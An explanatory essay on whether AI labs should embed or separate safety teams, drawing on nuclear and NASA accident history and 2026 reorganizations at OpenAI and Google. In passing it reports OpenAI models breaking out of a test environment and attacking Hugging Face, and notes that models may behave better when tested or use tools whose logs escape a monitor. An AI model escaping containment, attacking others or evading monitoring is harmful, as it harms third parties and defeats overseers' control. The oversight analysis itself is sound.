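# Embedded and independent safety teams: what aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight suggest for AI labs

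## What separates an embedded safety team from an independent one?

Companies that build hazardous technology organize their safety staff in two main ways. Embedded safety staff work inside the teams that build the product and report to those teams' managers. Independent safety staff report to someone other than the managers responsible for schedule and output, and those managers do not control their appointment or pay. Nuclear power and spaceflight have decades of experience with both arrangements, much of it gained from accidents. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, now face the same choice, and people on each side of the argument cite the older industries.

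The choice matters because production pressure, the pressure to meet schedule, cost or sales targets, competes with safety work. Embedded staff know the product well and can change it early, but they answer to the managers who feel that pressure most. Independent staff can more easily resist those managers, but they may hear about a design late or understand it less well than the people who made it.

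### The 2026 reorganizations

OpenAI moved its safety staff closer to its model builders in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a newsletter essay, reports that Glaese answers to the chief research officer, Mark Chen. OpenAI's safety staff therefore report to the chief executive through the head of research. Stan counts this as the second such merger in less than two years.

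Chen gave his reasons in a statement to Wired, which Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reproduced. He said it was important for safety work to be "integrated with frontier-model development" and to have an earlier and more direct part in launch decisions. He also said that OpenAI was training models at a much faster pace, that release cycles had shortened greatly, and that both changes had made safety work harder to coordinate. Faster releases favour embedding, because safety staff who sit far from the builders will struggle to keep up. But faster releases are also a form of production pressure, which favours a reporting line outside research. Gizmodo, in an otherwise mocking account of OpenAI's turnover of safety leaders, found no direct evidence that the company was cutting safety procedures to ship sooner.

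A second change at OpenAI is in dispute. Its Preparedness team judged whether new models posed catastrophic risks, for instance by helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after several of the company's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain as head of safety.

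The two accounts agree on more than their headlines suggest. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, noted after OpenAI's reply that nobody disputes the new arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams each own a subject such as biological or cyber risk. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), which the outlet corrected after hearing from the company, gave the departure of Dylan Scandinaro as head of preparedness as the only change to the team. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report at the time. The two sides still disagree about whether subject leads who are spread over several groups but share a superior amount to a team. Constantin thought that no single team now held the whole picture, while OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does. The stated motive is also less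 certain here than in July, because Chen's reasons come in his own words, while the explanation that OpenAI was "streamlining" before selling shares to the public comes from press accounts that attribute it to the company.

These changes came amid many departures. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, the former safety-team leader Sandhini Agarwal, and Joshua Achiam, who had led the mission alignment team until OpenAI disbanded it early in the year. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team had seven people, all of whom moved to other teams. Departures are weak evidence about independence because they don't show how much say the remaining staff have.

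Google moved its staff the other way, out of the organization that builds the models. In late August, the Wall Street Journal reported, based on an internal email, that Google would move a unit of about 90 people from its AI lab, Google DeepMind, to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy (summarized in Drecksler, 2026, *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team*). The unit tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies the psychological effects of chatbots. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the teams behind Gemini, Google's main AI model, were building. Some asked to join research groups staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also described internal concern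 that the team would become worse at spotting risks in new models.

Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its products. In 2024 it had given nearly the opposite reason for a different transfer, when *Building for our AI future* announced that Responsible AI teams in Google's research division would join DeepMind to be closer to where models are built. The two transfers may not have involved the same people, and Google had also recently moved other responsibility staff into a central Trust and Safety team, so the company has used both designs at once. Google's production pressure was also public. Earlier in August 2026, when DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day management, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote, "We have to accelerate all this work", in a message published in Axios' *Google DeepMind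 CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

### Research, safeguards and assurance

People who argue about "the safety team" often treat three kinds of work as one. Safety research is the study of how models go wrong and how to train them to behave as intended. Safeguard work is building things that prevent or limit harm, such as filters that block dangerous answers, monitors that watch a model's actions, and sealed environments for testing. Assurance is checking and judging whether a system is safe enough.

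OpenAI's safety groups do not follow these divisions. Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, described the groups during the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI, according to the live blog *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*. He said about 200 people worked on safety. An alignment team helped train models to fit human values, a safety systems team handled guardrails and evaluations, and the Preparedness team dealt with the company's framework for severe risks. Other groups wrote the rules for model behaviour and ran investigations. According to Constantin, the Preparedness team also designed ways to contain the risks it assessed. Stan described Heidecke's job as covering alignment, reward systems used in training, and evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which means one manager oversaw research, safeguards and assurance.

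There is a strong case for having people who work on safety research and safeguards work closely with the teams developing the model. A researcher who wants to change how a model learns has to reach the people training it, preferably before training ends. An engineer designing a monitor needs to know which tools the model will use. Someone else can test the results of their work and find out if they are poor.

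Assurance produces a judgement, and the people waiting for it usually want a particular answer. A reviewer who reports to the manager of a late product, or who helped build the safeguard under review, has a reason to interpret ambiguous evidence favourably. The case for independence therefore applies mainly to assurance. It applies to some extent to research, because a hurried manager can also deprive researchers of staff and computing power, but a protected budget would solve much of that problem.

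The Hugging Face attack led to a dispute of this kind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for severe risks, has two risk levels, High and Critical, and the company was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High for cybersecurity. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported outsiders' views on whether the attack counted as Critical. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that if it did not, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. The article also included the view that Critical might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of a computer's operating system. The wording allowed both readings, and OpenAI was interpreting it while wanting to keep developing its models.

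In August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in a blog post that the incident showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models", as quoted in The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*. His admission shows that the assessment was wrong, but not that production pressure was the cause. Outside reviewers using the same tests might have made the same mistake.

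### From the product team to the regulator

Safety reviewers can be closer to or more distant from the team that builds the product. In the closest arrangement, they sit inside that team and its manager directs their work. In a more distant one, the company keeps a separate safety team, whose head may report to the board, the chief executive or, as at OpenAI since July, a research executive. Delegated authority is more distant still, and lets the manufacturer's own employees use a regulator's power to approve a product. The US Federal Aviation Administration relies on it heavily, for instance by letting some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's aircraft. In the most distant arrangement, the reviewers work for a government regulator.

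A team's place on this range is only a rough guide to its independence, and five questions give a better one. Who appoints and pays the reviewers? A manager who controls their promotions can usually influence them without giving an order. Whom do they report to? That person hears bad news first and can withhold it. What can they see? Reviewers without access to the model, its logs and the raw test results must trust the company's description of them. Can they stop a release, or only advise against it? Can they speak publicly if the company overrules them? The table gives typical answers, though particular companies and countries differ.

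| | Staff inside the product team | Separate team in the company | Company staff with delegated authority | Outside regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who appoints and pays them?** | The product's managers | The company, through other managers | The company, under the regulator's rules | The state, sometimes out of fees from the industry |
| **To whom do they report?** | The product's managers | A safety head, then a senior executive or the board | Company managers, and the regulator for approvals | The head of the agency |
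| **What can they see?** | Nearly everything, early | What other teams share | Nearly everything in their area | What the law or the company opens to them |
| **Can they stop a release?** | Only by persuasion | If the company grants a veto | Yes, by withholding approval | Yes, where the law requires approval |
| **Can they speak publicly?** | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Usually, within secrecy rules |

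Public information answers some of these questions for OpenAI. Safety staff report through the research side of the company, and the July change was meant to let them see more and see it sooner. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a rule for pausing training and internal testing. When automated monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, and the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also halted one type of training on its latest models for two weeks that summer while it tightened its safeguards, and accepted considerable cost and delay from its new security requirements. These measures concern training and testing, however, and the research teams share in the decision. As for releases,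 The Next Web pointed out in August that OpenAI had not said who signed off on assessments of dangerous capabilities, or whether that person could stop a launch.

Google's transfer means the unit no longer reports to the managers who build Gemini, which looks like a gain in independence if reporting lines are the only test. But the staff expect to see less, and their new managers also have a conflict of interest. They are responsible for Google's dealings with governments, so they have a stake in how an unwelcome finding sounds.

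### What a second review adds

A second review helps less if both reviewers tend to miss the same faults. Engineers have a simple way to calculate this effect for duplicated equipment, such as a pair of backup pumps, called the beta-factor model of common-cause failure. It assumes that a fraction β (beta) of each component's failures comes from causes that disable both components together, such as a flood in the pump room, and that the rest affect each component separately.

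Suppose that each of two reviews misses 10% of serious faults. If the misses are independent, both reviews miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Now suppose that 30% of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause. With *q* for the miss rate of each review, the model gives:

P(both miss) = β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)² = 0.3 × 0.1 + (0.7 × 0.1)² = 0.03 + 0.0049 ≈ 3.5%

Of 1,000 serious faults, about 35 now get past both reviews instead of 10, and the shared causes account for 30 of the 35. If every miss had a shared cause, the second review would catch nothing that the first had missed.

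By the same arithmetic, a second reviewer whose misses were wholly independent of the first's could overlook 35% of serious faults and leave the same result, since 0.1 × 0.35 is also 3.5%. On these figures, an outsider can be more than three times as likely to miss a fault as a well-informed colleague and still be equally useful. An outsider with so little access that they miss half the faults would be less useful than the colleague, because 5% would then get past both reviewers.

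In an AI lab, the shared causes might include a common deadline, a common superior, the same set of tests, or the same belief about what a model cannot do. A new reporting line can remove the common superior and perhaps the common deadline, but it doesn't change the tests. An outside reviewer who reruns the company's own evaluations will miss the same problems those evaluations miss.

All these numbers, including the 10% and the 30%, are illustrative and don't come from measurements of real reviews. The model also simplifies by treating reviewers like machine parts. Unlike a pump with a second pump beside it, a reviewer may work less hard knowing that another check will follow. Reviewers also talk to each other, which can spread a mistake or correct it. Finally, the model counts only the faults that reviewers fail to notice. Sometimes a reviewer reports a fault but loses the argument, and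 then the outcome depends on who has the power to stop the release.

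## Does separate oversight withstand production pressure in nuclear power and spaceflight?

US nuclear power relies mainly on a separate regulator with its own inspectors. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed the plants. Congress split the commission in 1974 because those two roles conflicted. Licensing and inspection went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), while weapons work and reactor development went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

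### Checks inside and outside the plant

The NRC stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they have offices. They walk through the site regularly and can look at almost any record or piece of equipment, so they see much of what an embedded employee sees. But the NRC pays them, and they report to its regional offices. The agency has traditionally moved them to another site after several years so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff.

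Federal rules (10 CFR 50, Appendix B, Criterion I) also require the plant's operator to run its own check, using quality assurance staff who audit and inspect work that affects safety. These staff must report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". An NRC presentation (2009) reproduced the rule, and CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, still carried this wording in August 2026.

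The operator still employs the quality staff, so their independence depends on their reporting line and the law that backs it. The NRC employs its own inspectors, but only a few work at each plant. Nuclear power therefore uses both internal and external checks.

### Davis-Besse

In 2001 the NRC asked operators of certain reactors to check for cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor's lid, and wanted the most vulnerable plants to finish by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then shelved it and accepted a shutdown on 16 February instead, according to the anti-nuclear campaign group NIRS.

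The inspection found that boric acid from the leaking nozzles had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the reactor's cooling water. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, ranked the damage as the industry's most serious safety issue since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

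The NRC's Inspector General, an independent auditor within the agency, concluded that staff had allowed a delay of about six weeks largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy (ENR, *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*). The NRC (2003) replied that his report was "seriously inaccurate and misleading". Yet according to an attachment to that reply, considering the financial impact was in keeping with one of the agency's performance goals. Production pressure can thus reach a regulator that is wholly separate from the company, through an official goal to spare the industry expense.

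NRC staff had a reasonable defence of the delay itself. They knew about the cracking but not the hole, and an agency official said in Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) that they would have closed the plant immediately if they had known about it. The six extra weeks probably added little to damage that had built up over years.

The missed warning signs are harder to excuse. In 1999 workers had to clean deposits off the plant's air coolers nine times, after several years when the coolers had needed no cleaning. Nuclear Engineering International reported FirstEnergy's admission that its staff had recognized each problem but not what the problems meant together. During a shutdown in 2000, the resident inspector saw evidence of rust and boric acid on the reactor's lid, evidence that GAO reproduced. The inspector was independent and had access but still did not recognize the danger. By its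 own account, the NRC later gave inspectors more training in detecting corrosion and leaks and changed how it reviews a plant's safety culture. In a 2004 letter, it also complained that GAO's draft lacked balance.

### Fukushima

Unlike the United States, Japan had not separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

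An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, and described regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all electricity, but the regulators did not make the company act. In the early 1990s, regulators had also decided not to require plants to prepare for a long power failure, and had asked the companies to help write the justification.

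Japan also had a Nuclear Safety Commission outside the ministry to check the agency's work. The commission shared many of the agency's assumptions and depended on the same companies for expertise, so it added little protection. In 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with a Nuclear Regulation Authority under the Ministry of the Environment. The old arrangement had a built-in conflict of interest, so Fukushima is good evidence against housing a regulator with a promoter of the industry it regulates. It is weaker evidence about regulators with full legal independence, which the NRC had in 2002.

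### Safety staff inside NASA

NASA kept its safety offices inside the organization that flew the spacecraft. In January 1986 it lost the space shuttle Challenger and seven astronauts when hot gas escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in a booster rocket. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, titled a chapter of its 1986 report "The Silent Safety Program". In many hours of testimony, no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited them to the teleconference on the night before the launch, and none of them sat on the team that made key decisions during the countdown.

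NASA had few safety staff to invite. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware.

Safety staff also overlooked a pattern in the flight data. Inspectors found only one case of O-ring damage or leakage in the booster's main joints during the first nine flights. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half the missions had such problems. Marshall's director of reliability and quality said afterwards that the trend "jumps off the page" once someone puts the data together, but staff might have failed to do that even with a better reporting line.

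The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office independent of NASA's other programmes, whose head would report directly to the agency's administrator. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recounted that NASA created an office the same year but did not give its head direct authority over safety work, and that safety staff around the agency still depended on other programmes for money. GAO criticized this funding arrangement in 1990, but NASA kept it. In 2002 an outside task force proposed giving an independent safety group one of three "keys" needed to certify a launch, so that it could stop any flight.

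Seven more astronauts died in February 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The accident investigation board found that the shuttle programme bought safety services from NASA's centres, so it paid the people who were supposed to check it and decided how much checking to buy. One manager at the Johnson Space Center held four overlapping roles, one of which required him to independently assess his own work. Safety staff also lacked the means to do detailed analyses themselves, so they could only approve the programme's engineering or argue against people who almost always knew more.

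While Columbia was in orbit, a group of engineers asked for pictures of the damage. Programme managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence they needed. The safety staff at the relevant meetings said little.

### The Columbia board's remedy

The board recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would set the shuttle's technical standards and have sole authority to decide on exceptions. They would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund them directly, and they would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own budget and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

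Under this design, independent engineers make some decisions themselves instead of only commenting on other people's. That authority mattered because waivers had become routine. Of 4,222 shuttle components in the most serious hazard category, where a failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, 3,233 had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a NASA review.

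Two US Navy programmes, SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors, served as models. The Navy started SUBSAFE two months after it lost the submarine Thresher in 1963. SUBSAFE's programme managers can change a safety requirement only if the engineers who own it and a separate compliance group both agree. Naval Reactors is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion from research to disposal. Its director serves at least eight years, and its leaders ask for minority opinions. If nobody offers one, management must critically examine the issue itself.

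Naval Reactors also complicates the case for a separate safety team. The board noted that the engineers with technical authority there are responsible for safety themselves, rather than outside overseers. At NASA, by contrast, it found system safety engineering too far from mainstream engineering to have much influence on design, which supports the argument for keeping safety specialists close to the builders. The Navy kept its engineers deeply involved in the technology but did not make them responsible for cost and schedule.

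### How oversight erodes

Budget cuts can weaken oversight even when no one decides to abolish it. *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (National Academies, 1993) cited safety professionals who blamed complacency, politics and budget cuts for the decline of NASA's safety work before Challenger. The cuts continued in the 1990s, when NASA reduced the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40%, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The agency also cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half. The Columbia board traced some of this strain to the White House, Congress and NASA headquarters, in a passage quoted in Space.com's *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

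Schedules affect how people treat incomplete evidence. The timing and cost of a delay are known, while the danger is often only a possibility, as with the suspected cracks at Davis-Besse. When Columbia flew, NASA was under pressure to launch a section of the International Space Station on time, and investigating the foam properly could have delayed later flights.

Some information also gets lost as it moves up an organization. Engineers' 40-minute briefing on Columbia's foam strike became a three-minute item at the mission management meeting, and their worried e-mails did not reach the managers who ran that meeting. Safety staff can also filter out bad news without being pressed to. Before Challenger, the safety director at Johnson submitted a change that ended the reporting of many booster problems to senior shuttle managers. He later explained that he was trying to streamline the system.

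The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger launch and named another process, the normalization of deviance. It begins when equipment behaves in a way its designers did not intend. Engineers examine the problem, find a reason to accept it and fly again. When the flight succeeds, they treat that as evidence that the problem is tolerable, so the next, slightly worse case also looks normal. In Vaughan's account, people can follow every procedure and still end up accepting a serious danger, without any manager knowingly risking lives.

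Over 22 years of foam strikes, shuttle managers came to regard them as a maintenance matter. Two flights before Columbia's last, foam hit a booster rocket. NASA restated its earlier reasons for accepting foam loss and launched the next mission. The chair of Columbia's mission management team later called that reasoning "lousy" in an e-mail. An independent reviewer who had seen shuttles land safely after foam strikes for 22 years might also have stopped worrying about them.

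Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, put these pressures into one model in his 1997 paper *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*. He pictured an organization's daily work as a point moving inside three boundaries: economic failure, an unacceptable workload, and the limit of safe operation. Managers who cut costs push the point away from economic failure, and workers who look for easier methods push it away from overload. Both tend to move it toward the safety boundary. People see the budget and feel the workload every day, but they may learn where the safety boundary is only by crossing it. Rules and safety campaigns push the point back, and they must continue because the pressure to cut costs does not stop.

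Layers of protection can hide this drift, because when one weakens, the others usually prevent an accident. Each group can therefore cut back on its own layer without knowing how much the others have cut. In Rasmussen's terms, a safety team can push back steadily only if the people cutting costs don't also control its budget. The team must also test to find the boundary of safe operation, because past success doesn't show where it is. Rasmussen's model describes the forces at work but doesn't predict how fast an organization will drift. It is also easy to fit to any accident afterwards.

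These cases cannot show how much independence reduces the accident rate, because investigators write long reports about organizations that failed and seldom about similar ones that did not. If nine in ten hazardous programmes paid their own safety checkers and this had no effect on safety, about nine in ten accident reports would still describe that arrangement.

The Columbia board did look at successful organizations, but their figures don't settle the question either:

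- **Naval Reactors** had more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. With no accidents in that time, the true rate could still be as high as about one per 1,800 reactor-years (3/5,500, the usual 95% upper limit).
- **The Aerospace Corporation**, which independently verifies Air Force launches, had a failure rate of 2.9% on the launches it checked, against 14.6% for commercial ones. The rockets and budgets may have differed too. NASA, with the safety system that the board condemned, had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or 1.8%.
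- **The shuttle after Columbia** flew 22 more times without a loss. At the old rate of 1.8%, the chance of that was (1 − 0.018)²², or about two in three, so the clean record is weak evidence that the reforms worked.

The accident reports are much better evidence of how oversight fails, because investigators could read the e-mails, trace the funding and question the people involved.

### The NRC since 2025

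The NRC has lost some of its independence from the White House. In February 2025 President Trump put rulemaking by independent agencies, including the NRC, under the supervision of the Office of Management and Budget. In May he signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor. The order also required the agency to reconsider its radiation standards in consultation with the Departments of Defense and Energy. In June he fired Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners.

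The government argues that licensing had become too slow. In his order, Trump wrote that the US had authorized 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but that only two authorized since then had entered commercial operation. He also blamed hourly fees, which brought the NRC more money when reviews took longer, and an excessive fear of remote risks. High construction costs and cheap natural gas also discouraged new plants, so the comparison overstates the regulator's role. But hearings on disputed applications often took years, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), and Congress had asked for faster licensing in the ADVANCE Act of 2024.

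In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), the safety engineers Guerra and Khlaaf argued that AI companies' demand for electricity was driving the government to weaken nuclear safety. They wrote that the companies wanted 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028, while nuclear plants often take ten to twenty years to develop. They objected that the 18-month limit applied even to designs with no safety record. They also thought that the two departments Trump told the NRC to consult might lack expertise in radiation limits and had an incentive to speed up AI. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* drew on their work.

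Guerra and Khlaaf's dispute with the government is partly scientific. The NRC has based its standards on the linear no-threshold model, in which cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose and no dose is entirely safe. The model underlies the principle that operators should keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. Trump's order rejected the scientific basis for both. Guerra and Khlaaf acknowledged that the effects of low doses are uncertain, with some studies finding more risk than the model implies and others less. But they replied that international scientific bodies still consider the model the best available basis for protection, and that the order offered no tested alternative.

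In 2026 the NRC began carrying out the order on a large scale. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) described a 553-page licensing proposal in July. The same month the agency proposed removing its ALARA requirements. By early September it had almost finished proposing the rules the order called for, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*.

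Final rules followed in the autumn. Companies may now support an application with test data from reactors built under Energy or War Department demonstration programmes, although the NRC will still evaluate safety itself, as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reported. Hearings will begin before NRC staff finish their technical review, and most should end within about a year. In November the NRC said it would limit the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of independent experts, to new designs and other matters important to safety. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

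Some of these measures make the regulator faster without making it less independent. An earlier hearing can be as thorough as a late one, and an agency with a deadline can still refuse a licence. But White House control over rules does make the regulator less independent, as does a larger role for the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power. Both move the US partway back toward the arrangement that Congress ended in 1974.

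Cuts to reporting could also matter more than they appear to. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) summarizes a proposal that would reduce routine reports and record-keeping. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the new framework would keep strong safety margins while removing unnecessary constraints. At Davis-Besse, though, the early signs of trouble were routine maintenance problems that looked minor individually.

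Two members of Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, questioned the combined effect in a September letter to Nieh (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision. They supported efficient regulation, but asked for NRC staff's formal objections and a list of any inspections the agency had postponed to make time for the rewrite. They also asked what results would lead the NRC to restore a requirement it had removed.

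## How well do these lessons carry over to AI labs?

Critics can compare the NRC's new rules with its old ones, but they have little to compare an AI lab's rules with, because the labs mostly write their own rules on severe risks. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argued that because governments had not settled how much risk from AI is acceptable, the companies had set the limits themselves, without independent scrutiny.

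### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and Myers West took their standard from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr helped found the quantitative study of risk. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should only estimate how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do, and the public, through elected representatives and regulators, should decide how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered similar to the ordinary risks of daily life.

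Once a limit exists, engineers can work out how reliable each safeguard must be. Safety integrity levels (SILs) grade a protective device, such as an emergency shutdown valve, by how often it may fail when needed. Suppose a chemical process would explode once in 10 years without protection, and the public will accept one explosion in 50,000 years. The safeguards must cut the risk by a factor of 5,000, so they may fail in at most 0.02% of emergencies. This requires SIL 3.

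| Level | Permitted chance of failure when needed | Cut in risk | Tests without a failure needed to support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times | about 30,000 |

The ranges come from Khlaaf and Myers West. The last column applies the usual 95% limit, under which the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* after *n* tests without a failure. A lab that wanted to show that its monitor stops harmful actions by an AI agent at SIL 3 would need to test it on about 3,000 independent attempts without a miss. Even then, the result would hold only for attempts like those in the test. Unlike a valve under inspection, a model may behave better when it recognizes a test, and attackers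 adapt.

The labs' frameworks contain few numbers of this kind. Khlaaf and Myers West objected, for example, to claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", because the companies neither defined the term nor gave a probability. They also thought that labs had changed the meaning of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A traditional safety case is meant to show that the system meets an existing limit. Google DeepMind's framework instead derived a target from the safety case, so the company could use the same argument to set the target and to show that the system meets it.

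People who write safety cases may also look only for evidence that supports their claims. Khlaaf and Myers West replied that engineers already have a remedy in "defeaters", which are specific reasons a claim might be false. They cited work by Robin Bloomfield, Kate Netkachova and John Rushby. For an AI monitor, one defeater might be that the agent can use a tool whose logs never reach the monitor. The company must then answer the objection or weaken its claim. Embedded staff may know the best objections, but they have little reason to raise them just before a deadline. The method therefore works better with a challenger from outside the project.

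All this favours outside assurance over any in-house team, because even a safety team that reports to the board is part of a company that chooses its own limit. But outsiders need not do all the checking. Starr proposed numbers for others to approve, and at nuclear plants the operator's own quality staff check work against federal rules. Khlaaf and Myers West's paper does not discuss dissolved in-house teams, but their argument implies that such a team's position within the company is secondary.

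Their paper was mainly about military AI, and it treated harm from models acting on their own as speculative. That view is hard to defend now that OpenAI's models have broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, in 2026. The paper's discussion of thresholds has held up better, since outside experts could not agree after the attack whether the models had crossed the Critical threshold in OpenAI's framework.

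### Robinson's call for nuclear-style planning

David Robinson drew on the same industries after three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. When he resigned in October 2026, he wrote in The Atlantic that "the time for trial and error is over", according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). He was criticizing "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge.

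*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not lead to disaster. He also called for government regulation in an interview summarized in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*. Robinson, who was not a programmer, led the staff who explained the models and their risks to the public, so he saw many launches closely but did not run the tests.

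OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. A spokesperson told Reuters that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company also said it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It had some evidence for its reply, since according to Constantin it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that same week after the model failed the company's own safety tests.

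The cancelled launch shows that a lab whose safety staff report through research can still stop a release. But OpenAI was under close public scrutiny at the time, and a failed test is easier to act on than the ambiguous evidence that NASA's safety staff and the inspectors at Davis-Besse mostly faced.

Whether Robinson or OpenAI is right depends on how bad the next failure could be. Trial and error works well when failures are small and people can repair the damage, but not when a single failure could do permanent harm. Neither side can measure how likely such a failure is. Robinson's layers would also have to avoid the shared causes of failure that weaken a second review.

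### Ball's case for integration

The policy writer Dean Ball made a case against separate safety teams in *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'* (2024), after OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team. He argued that they "tend to corrode healthy institutions". In his view, they act as an internal police force, which creates an "us vs. them" dynamic. Engineers and managers then learn to discount even legitimate warnings, and everyone else comes to treat safety as a box to tick. He cited Challenger and Columbia as examples, saying managers had ignored the concerns of safety teams.

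Ball also thought that separate teams come to focus narrowly on regulatory compliance and policing employees, because they are remote from much of a complex system and have too many objectives. His examples were Fukushima and Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 workers. He quoted the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who warned that safety bureaucracies can replace workers' ethical responsibility with accountability to people who don't do the work.

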